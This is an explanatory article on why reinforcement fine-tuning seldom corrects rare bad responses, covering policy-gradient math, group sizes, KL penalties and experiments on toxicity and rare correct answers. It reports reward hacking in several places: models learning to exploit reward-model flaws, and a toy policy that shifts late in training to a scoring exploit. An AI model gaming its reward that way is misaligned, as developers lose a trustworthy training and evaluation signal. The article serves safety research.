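# Rare Behaviors That Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Never Samples

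## What are rare behaviors, and how does reinforcement fine-tuning work?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model generates responses to prompts, a scoring procedure grades each response, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones. Developers use it to make models more helpful, better at mathematics and programming, and less likely to produce harmful text.

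Reinforcement fine-tuning scores only the responses that the model generates. If a bad response is so improbable that it never comes up in training, it never receives a low score. It may still come up after release, when a widely used model answers far more requests than it did in training. This raises the concern that rare bad behaviors survive reinforcement fine-tuning nearly unchanged. Whether they do depends on what "rare" means and on what a training step changes.

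### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The early Llama models, to take an example that Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) give in *RLHF Deciphered*, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Sampling software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes a fresh set for the next position. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

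P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, a *policy*.

The softmax function, which turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, never gives exactly zero. Every possible response therefore has some probability, however small, unless the sampling software discards the least likely tokens. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. A 200-token response in which each token had a 90% chance has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion. Nearly every long response is rare by this measure, including good ones, so the low probability of one exact wording is very little evidence that a behavior is rare.

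A *behavior* here is a set of responses that share a property, such as giving harmful instructions, in a stated range of prompts or situations. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those responses, and the behavior is rare only when that sum is tiny. For a single prompt, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this sum the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled response shows the behavior. Instructions for making chlorine gas could be worded in thousands of ways, each very unlikely, and still have an elicitation probability of one in a hundred.

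### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of one large run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The run trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic. Each step used 32 questions and 16 responses to each, for a total of 512 responses. The 16 responses to one question form a *group*. The model under training writes all of them itself. *On-policy sampling* means training on responses that the current version of the model generated. In practice, some responses come from a slightly older version. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so the model had already changed by the last few updates in each round.

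Each response then gets a *reward*, which is a single number. A program can calculate the reward when the answer is checkable. DeepSeek's programs compared final answers to mathematics problems with known solutions and ran code against test cases. No such program exists for helpfulness or harmlessness, so developers train a second neural network, called a *reward model*, to predict how a response would be judged. For the later model DeepSeek-R1, the company trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that models tend to learn to exploit flaws in reward models during large-scale training.

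A raw reward is hard to interpret alone, because the same score may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. The algorithm therefore subtracts a baseline, usually some kind of average, and the difference is the *advantage*: how much better or worse the response did than expected. The choice of baseline is one of the main differences between the standard algorithms, which Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out as follows:

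- REINFORCE, the simplest, typically uses the average reward over the batch. A common variant uses the average of the other responses to the same prompt.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an additional network to predict the eventual reward from each point in the text, and uses that prediction.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used, takes the average reward of the group and then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

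A small calculation shows how much the reward signal in GRPO depends on which responses are sampled. Suppose 15 responses in a group of 16 are acceptable and earn a reward of 1, while one is harmful and earns 0. The mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation 0.24, so the harmful response has an advantage of about −3.9 and each of the others about +0.26. Training therefore pushes against the harmful response about 15 times as strongly as it pushes toward any one of the others. But if all 16 responses are acceptable and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes no reward signal, however likely a seventeenth response was to be harmful.

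The *policy gradient* update raises the probability of sampled responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. PPO and GRPO also limit how far the probabilities can move in one round.

Many recipes add a brake. A policy under strong pressure from a reward model can drift into odd, repetitive text that happens to score well, and the *KL penalty* discourages this by charging the model for moving away from its starting point. *KL divergence* is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty enters the reward like this:

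adjusted reward = reward − β × KL(current policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO adds the same term directly to the training objective. The algorithm estimates the divergence by averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the current and reference policies assign to the responses the model has just generated. So the penalty, like the reward, is computed only from sampled responses. DeepSeek set β at 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest version every 400 steps. Some developers have since dropped the penalty. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained without it.

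### Two kinds of rarity

A behavior can be rare because the model is very unlikely to show it on an ordinary prompt. Imagine a plain request for help with a phishing email, which the model refuses 999,999 times in a million. A behavior can also be rare because the situation that brings it out is rare, although in that situation the model shows it readily. Imagine that developers train a model on single questions, that a company then gives it access to a mailbox, and that it forwards passwords half the time when a message asks for them in a certain tone. Over all requests, the rate of a behavior is

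rate = sum over prompts of (share of requests with that prompt × elicitation probability for that prompt)

and a rate of one in a million can come from a tiny second factor or from a tiny first one.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish two axes of safety testing, the distribution of inputs that elicit harm and the distribution of outputs for any one input. They argue that most existing tests vary the inputs but take only one or a few responses to each. For some of the prompts they tested, a harmful response appeared only after 10,000 samples or more. Jones and colleagues also separate two ways a test can miss a failure. Deployment may involve many more requests than the test did, or different ones, which is *distribution shift*.

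The claim that training leaves rare behaviors unchanged applies to both cases, but for different reasons. When the behavior is an unlikely response to a common prompt, training misses it by chance, and enough extra samples would eventually include it. When the behavior depends on an unfamiliar situation, extra samples from the same training prompts don't help, because none of them begins in that situation. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as modifying behavior in the states that the current model visits, where a state is the prompt plus any text the model has written so far. Countless states go unvisited because any conceivable text could be a prompt, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out, so the method relies heavily on the model's ability to generalize.

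### What a million samples can miss

Suppose that training draws N relevant samples, meaning responses to prompts on which the behavior could occur, and that each shows the behavior with probability p. The chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^N, which for small p is very close to e^(−pN). With N at one million:

| Probability per response | Chance that a million samples all miss it | Expected appearances in a billion relevant requests |
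|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 10 |

Whether training ever samples a behavior depends sharply on p, the behavior's probability per sample. A run of one million samples will almost certainly produce a behavior with a probability of one in 100,000, about ten times on average, but will almost certainly never produce one with a probability of one in 100 million. A 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once requires roughly 3/p samples, or 30 million for a behavior with a probability of one in ten million.

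A million samples relevant to one particular kind of harm is a generous figure for runs like those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 2. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million responses, but all of them answered questions in mathematics, programming and logic. DeepSeek-R1's second reinforcement stage used general prompts and the reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. If the batch size stayed at 512, those 400 steps produced about 205,000 responses, and only some of those answered safety prompts. A public run that Lambert charts, on the open model OLMo 2, produced about a million responses in total. Other developers may well sample far more.

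The figure of a billion requests is easier to defend. ChatGPT's users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, so a billion requests was less than ten hours of traffic. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Only requests where the behavior could occur count, and if those are one message in a thousand, a billion of them take about 400 days at the 2025 rate. The behavior would then take longer to appear a thousand times, but it would still not be unlikely to appear once.

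The table treats samples as independent, which overstates the chance that training samples behaviors that depend on an unusual situation. All the responses in a group share a prompt, so a million responses in groups of 16 cover at most 62,500 prompts. A situation that accounts for one prompt in a million has about a 94% chance of being missing from a set that size. That figure assumes that developers drew their training prompts from the same mix as real requests. If the situation did not exist when they assembled the prompts, the chance is 100%.

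The table also holds p fixed, but training changes it. A behavior that starts at one in a hundred comes up often in the early steps, and training corrects it each time. As the behavior becomes rarer, so do the corrections. Some rare behaviors in a finished model may therefore have started out common, with training reducing them to about the level at which sampling stopped finding them.

### The claim in two forms

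Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in the introduction to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly reduces the probability of a low-reward response only if the model samples that response. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, in two ways. Raising the probability of some responses takes probability away from others, because probabilities sum to one. Lowering the probability of similar responses may also generalize to the unsampled response. They later test this mechanism in experiments.

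That passage supports a *weak form* of the claim, that training does not directly correct a behavior it never samples. The *strong form* is that training leaves the probability of such a behavior unchanged. The weak form follows almost directly from the definition of on-policy training. The strong form also requires that neither indirect route has any effect, which is doubtful because long responses hardly ever repeat word for word. If updates affected only the exact responses that the model had sampled, reinforcement fine-tuning would barely work, and it plainly does work. It is still unclear how far the effect spreads, and in particular whether it spreads from thousands of ordinary acceptable answers to a kind of harmful answer that no group ever contained.

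The weak form also applies to rewards, since a behavior that never appears in training cannot earn one. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes earlier safety training as a buffer because it makes harmful responses so unlikely that later training, in an environment that rewards harm, seldom samples and reinforces them. In one such environment, two base models of about 7 billion parameters, which had no safety training, learned to exploit the reward in harmful ways, while safety-trained chat models of the same size showed little or none of this behavior.

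Reinforcement fine-tuning can indirectly change the probability of an unlikely response to a common prompt, either by changing the probabilities of other responses to that prompt or through generalization. If training never included the prompt, the probability can change only through generalization. Probabilities sum to one separately for each prompt, so making a good answer to one question more likely doesn't by itself make a bad answer to another less likely. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that generalization will improve the model's responses to prompts it wasn't trained on.

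## What does a policy gradient do to responses it has not sampled?

The strong form of the claim, that training leaves an unsampled behavior's probability unchanged, is false if either normalization or generalization changes that probability. The effect of normalization can be calculated exactly in a simplified *tabular* model, where the policy for one prompt is a list of possible responses, each with its own adjustable score, or *logit*. Changing one logit doesn't change the others, so the model has no generalization. This makes it a poor approximation of a neural network, but it shows what the update rule does by itself.

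### The update for one response

The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (sum over j of exp(z_j))

A small increase in z_i raises p_i by p_i(1 − p_i) times that increase, and lowers every other probability p_j by p_i × p_j times it. Write r_i for the reward of response i and J for the average reward, which is the sum of p_j × r_j. The effect of z_i on the average reward is then

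dJ/dz_i = r_i p_i (1 − p_i) − (sum over j ≠ i of r_j p_j p_i) = p_i (r_i − J)

The policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to that logit's effect on J, so p_i(r_i − J) is also the logit's expected change per unit of time. One unit of time is one update with a learning rate (step size) of 1, or a hundred updates with a learning rate of 0.01.

The term r_i − J is the advantage of the response. It is multiplied by p_i because the response contributes only when the model produces it. A terrible response with a probability of one in a million has a large negative advantage, but its expected push is only a millionth of that advantage. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) makes the same point about whole sequences of tokens, where most of the gradient comes from those that already have a high probability.

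With many prompts, the formula gains another factor. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) multiply p_i and the advantage by the share of training spent in the state where the response occurs. If training never visits a state, the gradient for every response in that state is exactly zero. They construct a case in which training therefore settles permanently on a policy that behaves badly in the unvisited state. A rare response or a rare state can each bring the gradient close to zero.

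### Why the decline slows down

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. If the bad response has probability p, the average reward is 1 − p. The bad response's logit changes at a rate of −p(1 − p), and the good response's logit at +p(1 − p). Converting the logits back to probabilities gives

dp/dt = −2p²(1 − p)²

For small p this is very nearly −2p², and the solution is

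1/p = 1/p₀ + 2t

where p₀ is the starting probability. Each further hundredfold reduction takes a hundred times as long:

| Fall in the bad response's probability | Time units needed |
|---|---|
| 1% to 0.01% | 4,950 |
| 0.01% to 0.0001% | 495,000 |
| 0.0001% to 0.000001% | 49,500,000 |

The p² arises because the push on the logits is proportional to p, and a given change in the logits changes a small probability in proportion to its size. A bad response with a probability of 1% loses about 2% of that probability per time unit, while one with a probability of one in a million loses about two millionths of it.

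Mei and colleagues generalize this result to any finite list of responses with rewards between 0 and 1. They prove that the shortfall from the best possible average reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and no faster. For large t and a learning rate of at most 1, the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the reward gap between the best response and the runner-up. In the two-response case, Δ is 1 and the shortfall is p, so p is at least 1/(6t), which is consistent with the 1/(2t) above. Their proof assumes that the algorithm knows the exact gradient, so the decline is slow even with perfect information about the rare response.

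Actual training estimates the gradient from samples, so p declines unevenly. When the baseline is the true average reward, draws of the bad response account for a share 1 − p of the expected decline, and draws of the good response account for the rest. At a probability of 0.01%, the bad response's share is 99.99%. The smooth 1/t curve is an average over many training runs. In any single run, p hardly moves for long stretches and then drops when the bad response is sampled. If the bad response is never sampled, p falls by only a small fraction of the expected amount.

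### Groups with equal rewards, and groups with one failure

GRPO replaces the true average reward with the group's average, so it depends completely on sampled failures, and equal rewards within a group produce no update. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that this happens both when a model is confidently right and when it is confidently wrong. Such groups are common. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) discarded them while training a model on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. Only 41% of the samples remained with 16 responses per prompt, and 62% remained with 512.

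A single failure in the group changes this sharply. In a group of N responses, that failure's advantage is −√(N − 1), which is −3.9 in the earlier example of 16 responses and −2.65 in a group of eight. The advantage does not depend on how unlikely or how bad the failure was. In the group of eight, if the other seven rewards are equal, a reward of −100 gives the same −2.65 as a reward of 0, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap.

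In the two-response model, one such update at a learning rate of 1 roughly halves the failure's probability. The failure would have to be sampled about seven times for its probability to fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The updates are strong enough, but the waits between them grow as the failure becomes rarer. At one in 10,000, a group of eight responses contains the failure about once in 1,250 groups, and at one in a million, about once in 125,000. The wait for the seventh sample of the failure makes up about half of the total wait.

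Dividing by the standard deviation therefore speeds up the decline only by a constant factor while failures are much rarer than one per group. The expected failure probability still falls as 1/t, but about √(N − 1) times as fast, or 2.6 times for groups of eight. The improvement would be greater with groups so large that each contains many failures. The failure probability p would then follow 1/√p = 1/√p₀ + t, so falling from 1% to 0.01% would take 90 time units and the next hundredfold fall would take 900. This is an instance of a result by Davis and Recht, which *Beyond Log Likelihood* cites, that several popular algorithms maximize a transformed version of the success probability when rewards are right-or-wrong. But if a failure has a probability of one in a million, a group would need many millions of responses to a single prompt to contain many failures.

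The dependence on varied rewards is not peculiar to tabular policies. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a bound for any neural network that produces its token probabilities through a softmax:

size of the expected gradient for a prompt ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the response and γ measures how sensitive the network's logits are to its parameters. If a failure with probability p is the only source of variation in a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is about √p, and the bound shrinks as p^(1/3). This decline is much slower than the tabular model's, so the theorem allows for larger gradients in real networks, but it does show that the expected gradient for the prompt goes to zero as the failure becomes rare.

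Razin and colleagues focused mainly on prompts where a model almost always does badly, so that training has no better response to reinforce. Their theorem applies equally to prompts where the model almost always does well. They prove a matching result for PPO. They also explain why Adam, the usual optimization algorithm, doesn't solve the problem even though it rescales small gradients. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with nearly uniform rewards still contributes very little compared with the other prompts.

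### What normalization does

Now suppose a group produces an update but does not include response i, whose logit is z_i. Each sampled response with advantage A pushes its own logit up by A and every logit, including z_i, down by A times the probability of the corresponding response. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so the downward pushes on z_i cancel and, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, z_i does not change. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses this result to help explain how training loses rare correct answers.

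Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work with a slightly different version of the update, in which an unsampled response counts as having a reward of zero. Its logit then changes by

Δz_i = −(η/N) × S × p_i

where η is the learning rate and N the group size. S is a summary of the group: the reward for a correct response times the total probability of the distinct correct responses sampled, plus the reward for an incorrect response times the total probability of the distinct incorrect ones. A group dominated by correct responses has a positive S and pushes all unsampled logits down. A group dominated by incorrect responses can have a negative S, which pushes them up. For a response with a probability of one in a million, either push is negligible. And the true reward of the unsampled response appears nowhere in the formula.

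The probability of the response can still change, because probabilities must sum to one:

relative change in p_i ≈ Δz_i − (sum over j of p_j Δz_j)

The sum is the same for every response, so when Δz_i is zero for the unsampled responses, their probabilities all rise or fall by the same percentage, however good or dangerous they are.

That percentage can be positive or negative. For example, a model might give an acceptable answer 30% of the time, a rude one almost 70% of the time, and dangerous instructions 0.01% of the time. If a group of eight samples contains two acceptable answers and six rude ones, one update at a learning rate of 1, without dividing by the standard deviation, raises the logit of the acceptable answer and lowers that of the rude one. The other answers gain the probability that the rude one loses, so the dangerous answer becomes about 6% more likely. Later in training,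 when the acceptable answer has a probability of 99%, a group with seven acceptable answers and one rude one makes the dangerous answer about 10% less likely. Lochab and colleagues describe unsampled responses as losing probability, which is true of the later update but not of the earlier one.

Over a whole run, these losses in probability can add up. Suppose the rude answer starts at 1% and the dangerous one at one in 10 million. Training that brings the rude answer down to 0.01%, without ever sampling the dangerous one, also brings the dangerous answer down to about one in 100 million. Half of the widening gap between the logits of the acceptable and rude answers comes from the rise in the acceptable answer's logit, which lowers the probability of every other response too. So the strong form of the claim is false even in a model with no generalization. But the dangerous answer becomes only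 ten times rarer, while the rude one becomes a hundred times rarer. A rare good answer would also become ten times rarer, and the effect ends once the common failure stops appearing in groups.

Liu and colleagues study normalization from the side of correct answers. They divide the change in the total probability of correct responses into the contributions of sampled correct, sampled incorrect and unsampled responses. The sampled responses always raise the total or leave it unchanged. The unsampled responses contribute

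S × (Q₊ × U₋ − Q₋ × U₊)

up to a constant factor. Q₊ and Q₋ are the total probabilities of correct and incorrect responses, and U₊ and U₋ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the unsampled ones. This contribution can be negative, so a small group may lower the probability of a correct answer overall. A response with probability p adds p²(1 − p)^N to these sums on average, and the amount falls as N grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that large enough groups reliably increase the total.

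The guarantee concerns total probability and gives little protection against a rare failure. For p equal to one in a million, p²(1 − p)^N is about one in a trillion at both N = 16 and N = 512. The value is small because the response contributes so little to the total probability, and it hardly changes with N because a group of either size will almost certainly miss the response.

### Groups that produce an update but miss the rare response

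How often does a group change the policy while missing a particular kind of response? Plyusov and colleagues calculate this for rare correct answers, such as an unusual way to solve a mathematics problem. Let μ be the probability of any correct answer and τ the probability of the rare kind. The chance that N samples contain none of the rare kind is (1 − τ)^N. Some of those groups produce no update because all their rewards are equal. Either every response is correct but of a common kind, with probability (μ − τ)^N, or every response is incorrect, with probability (1 − μ)^N. Subtracting both leaves the *tail-miss* probability:

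P(update, but no rare answer) = (1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, it rises and then falls as the group grows:

| Group size N | Chance of an update that misses the rare answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 32 | 0.72 |
| 128 | 0.28 |
| 512 | 0.006 |

At a group size of N = 2, half of the groups have equal rewards and produce no update. At N = 512, nearly every group contains the rare answer. Group sizes like 8 and 16, which are common in practice, often produce an update but often miss the rare answer. These updates raise the probability of the sampled correct answers, partly at the expense of the unsampled correct ones. Plyusov and colleagues prove that the unsampled correct answers can lose probability even while the total probability of a correct answer grows. They simulated this with a softmax policy over 128,000 responses, 10,000 of them correct.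 Medium-sized groups concentrated the probability on a small subset of the correct responses, while very small and very large groups preserved more of them. The most harmful range of group sizes depends on the starting distribution, and Plyusov and colleagues warn against treating the range in their simulation as a prediction for language models.

For a rare *bad* behavior, the calculation is the same with the roles of correct and incorrect exchanged:

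P(update, but no rare failure) = (1 − τ)^N − (1 − μ − τ)^N − μ^N

Suppose 99% of responses are acceptable, nearly 1% have some ordinary fault, and 0.01% contain dangerous instructions. About 85% of groups of 16 have equal rewards, 15% produce an update without containing a dangerous response (the tail-miss probability), and 0.16% contain one. If the dangerous response were the only possible failure, the tail-miss probability would be zero, because every group would either contain the failure or produce no update from its rewards.

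When an update misses a rare correct answer and normalization shrinks its probability, the model loses something useful, but the same shrinkage is welcome when the missed response is dangerous. Tail misses therefore threaten the variety of good answers more than safety, at least in the tabular model. The problem of coverage applies to both kinds of response. A group of 512 samples is large enough to catch a response with a probability of 1 in 100, but far too small for one with a probability of one in a million.

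### Responses with the same reward

The factor p_i also matters when two responses earn equal rewards. If both have reward r, the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(r − J)

When r is above the average, the more likely response increases its lead. Suppose two equally good responses start at 2% and 1%, and a bad one at 97%. By the time training has cut the bad response to 1%, the good ones are at about 97% and 1.9%. The ratio between them has grown from two to one to about fifty to one, even though both receive the same reward.

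Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's condition before reinforcement learning shapes the outcome, calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" dynamics. It proves that when two best responses earn equal reward, the ratio of the more likely one's probability to the other's keeps growing. Lochab and colleagues derive a similar result for GRPO and compare it to a Pólya urn, in which drawing a ball of one color adds more balls of that color. With finite samples, one response can pull ahead even if both start out equally likely, because it may come up more often by chance, gain probability, and then be sampled more often as a result. Once a response's probability falls far below 1/N, it rarely appears in a group, and Lochab and colleagues consider the loss effectively irreversible under on-policy sampling.

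This matters for bad behavior when the reward fails to detect it. In one of Geodesic's simulations, a policy can complete a task faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8, or exploit a flaw in the scoring, for a reward of 1. If the exploit starts out rare enough, the policy learns the faithful solution first. With further training it moves to the exploit, because the exploit's advantage remains positive. Mei and colleagues found a similar delay of more than 7,000 steps using exact gradient updates. Their example had three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, and the policy first favored the second-best response. A rare behavior that scores well can therefore stay rare for most of a run and still become dominant at the end. Geodesic stresses that its toy models do not prove that language models behave this way.

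The same equation has the opposite effect on responses that score badly. Their reward r is below J, so the more common failure shrinks faster and the gap narrows. If one failure starts at 1% and another at 0.01%, the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 11 by the time the common one reaches 0.01%. This kind of training brings the frequency of common failures closer to that of rare ones without removing either.

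### The ideal result under a KL penalty

Everything so far describes how the policy moves. With a KL penalty it is also possible to calculate where it should end up. The objective is to maximize

(sum of p_i r_i) − β × (sum of p_i ln(p_i / p₀_i))

where p₀ is the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. That requires r_i − β ln(p_i / p₀_i) to be the same for every response, which gives

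p_i = p₀_i × exp(r_i / β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Zhao and colleagues note that distributions of this form, a policy reweighted by the exponential of a reward, are solutions to KL-penalized reinforcement learning. The optimum that Mei and colleagues give for a bonus on *entropy*, which rewards spreading probability widely, is the special case in which all responses start out equally likely.

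Relative to a good response whose reward is higher by Δr, the optimum multiplies a bad response's probability by exp(−Δr/β). With Δr = 1 and β = 0.1, this relative probability falls by a factor of about 22,000. The factor is the same whether the failure starts at 1% or at one in 10 million, and it never reduces a probability to zero. A stronger penalty makes the reduction smaller, with a factor of only about 7 at β = 0.5. With DeepSeek's β of 0.001, the factor is e^1000, so any failure with a reward lower by a full point would in practice disappear.

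In this model, therefore, rare failures survive because training stops long before it reaches the optimum. Their rarity would not protect them at the optimum itself. Progress is slow because the gradient of the penalized objective still contains the factor p_i. At β = 0.1, a failure that starts at one in 10 million should end at about 4.5 in a trillion. At the unpenalized pace of 1/p = 1/p₀ + 2t, that would take roughly 110 billion time units, and the penalty slows the last part further. Mei and colleagues find the same obstacle for the entropy bonus. The bonus changes the convergence from a 1/t decline to an exponential one, but in their proof each step closes at most a fraction of the remaining distance. That fraction is the learning rate times the strength of the bonus times the probability of the least likely response. If the list includes a one-in-a-million response, this guarantees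 almost no progress within a realistic number of steps.

The algorithm estimates the penalty from generated responses, so an unsampled failure contributes neither a low reward nor a correction from the penalty. When all the responses in a group receive equal rewards, only the penalty updates the model. It pulls the sampled responses back toward their starting probabilities. If training had made those responses more likely, this pull returns some probability to all the others, including the failure.

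### What the tabular model leaves out

The tabular model becomes unrealistic when each entry in the list is an exact wording. If the good and bad behaviors each consist of a thousand equally likely wordings, each logit gets about a thousandth of the update, and the bad behavior declines a thousand times more slowly. Real responses have vastly more possible wordings, so the tabular model implies that a language model should learn almost nothing from reinforcement fine-tuning. Lochab and colleagues avoid this problem by letting each entry stand for a cluster of solutions with the same underlying strategy. This assumes that an update on one wording applies fully to all the others in its cluster and not at all to anything outside it.

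In a neural network, responses share parameters, and the overlap is a matter of degree. To a first approximation, an update on a sampled response y with advantage A changes the log-probability of an unsampled response y′ by

Δ ln p(y′) ≈ η × A × (∇ ln p(y) · ∇ ln p(y′))

The gradient ∇ ln p is the direction to move the parameters to make a response more likely, and the dot product measures how closely two such directions align. If they align, making one response more likely also makes the other more likely, and if they are opposed, it makes the other less likely. The directions for a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request may be opposed, in which case rewarding refusals makes harmful answers less likely even if training never sampled them. But a harmful answer may also share its language, tone and opening words with acceptable answers, and become more likely along with them. As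 with normalization, the reward of the unsampled response is not part of the calculation.

Shared parameters also connect different prompts, which the tabular model treats separately. This matters most for prompts whose groups always have equal rewards. Those rewards produce no update, so any correction has to come from other prompts, where the model still fails often enough for the rewards to differ. For example, a model that learns to refuse a blunt request for a weapon may also become less likely to answer a subtle one. The tabular equations do not limit the size of this effect in either direction, so only measurements on trained models can establish it.

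## Do experiments show rare failures surviving training?

Researchers normally measure how often a trained model misbehaves by sampling from it, but these samples can miss a rare failure by chance, just as training can. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by running an experiment small enough that they could add up the probability of every bad output.

### An exact count over two tokens

They trained DistilGPT2, a small early language model, on a single prompt, "This man is a", and let it write at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, most of them swear words. Running the model once gives the probability that the first token is on the list. Running it again after each of the roughly 50,000 other possible first tokens gives the probability that the second token is on the list. Multiplying each second-token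 probability by the probability of its first token, then adding the results to the probability of a bad first token, gives the exact probability of a bad output. This includes outputs too rare to find with any practical amount of sampling.

Two standard algorithms, PPO and a version of REINFORCE, quickly reduced the probability of a bad output early in training but reduced it little after that. The researchers' own method, which trains a second model to find bad outputs and then makes them less likely, kept reducing the probability until the end of training. They plot the curves on a logarithmic scale and describe their method's final probability as "much lower", but don't quantify the difference. Average reward ended up nearly the same for all the methods, so a developer could not have told the resulting models apart from average reward alone.

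The leveling off fits the tabular model's 1/t decline. On a logarithmic scale, such a curve drops steeply and then looks almost flat while still falling. The experiment therefore shows the slowdown in a neural network whose responses share parameters. It also shows that the network could have gone lower, since it did so with a different choice of training samples. It does not show that standard training had no effect on the outputs it rarely sampled.

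The experiment used one prompt and two-token outputs, which leaves out most of what could help or hurt in a real run. Training on other prompts had no chance to correct the model. A single word was also enough to make an output bad, whereas dangerous instructions run to hundreds of tokens and the model could turn away from them at many points. The trained model had collapsed into phrases such as "member member", and no developer would release a model like that. Adding a strong KL penalty restored ordinary phrases such as "college professor", and the method that seeks out bad outputs still offered a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs than the versions of REINFORCE in the comparison.

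The list of 19 tokens also defines bad outputs narrowly. Near the end of training, the second model typically found outputs such as "member ass", but "ass" is not on the list. The exact total therefore omits other toxic outputs that the classifier penalizes.

A side result from the same work offers tentative evidence that training does affect outputs it seldom samples. In preliminary tests on a model of 135 million parameters, Zhao and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward of every output that scored below a threshold. A looser threshold, which also penalized moderately bad outputs, reduced the number of extremely bad outputs more than a threshold that penalized only the extreme ones. They suspect that the model generalized from the moderate cases to the severe ones. If so, penalizing common mild failures can partly correct rare severe ones that are never penalized directly.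 However, they give no figures for the comparison, and the looser threshold may have helped for other reasons.

### Rare correct answers

There is much more evidence about rare correct answers than about rare bad ones, because a program can grade mathematics and researchers can easily sample hundreds of answers to each problem. This evidence bears on safety because a response's reward doesn't affect the update unless the response is sampled. To a first approximation, then, training has the same effect on an unsampled bad answer as on an unsampled good one in the same position.

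The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. At k = 256, a problem has an even chance of counting as solved if each attempt succeeds 0.27% of the time. The score responds mostly to success rates between about 0.1% and 1%. Successes at these rates rarely appear in a group of eight samples, but they are thousands of times more common than a one-in-a-million failure.

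In the 128,000-response simulation by Plyusov and colleagues, medium-sized groups reduced the variety of correct responses the most. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics with GRPO at five group sizes to see whether the same pattern appeared. To track individual rare answers, they took a fixed set of correct solutions that were unlikely under the model before training and measured how much their negative log-likelihood rose. A larger rise means that training made those solutions less likely.

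| Group size | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Rise in negative log-likelihood of rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% | – |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

The last column shows that these solutions became less likely at every group size, even though each is a long text that the model almost certainly never reproduced word for word during training. This suggests that training also changes the probability of responses it never samples. The effect was largest at a group size of eight, which fits the idea that medium-sized groups often produce an update while missing the rare answer. Plyusov and colleagues claim only a qualitative match.

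The row for a group size of two shows why exact wordings and behaviors must be considered separately. The old rare solutions became slightly less likely, but the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than before training, evidently because it had found other ways to solve them. Similarly, a safety test that tracked the likelihood of a few fixed harmful texts could show a decline even if the model had become more likely to produce similar harm in different words.

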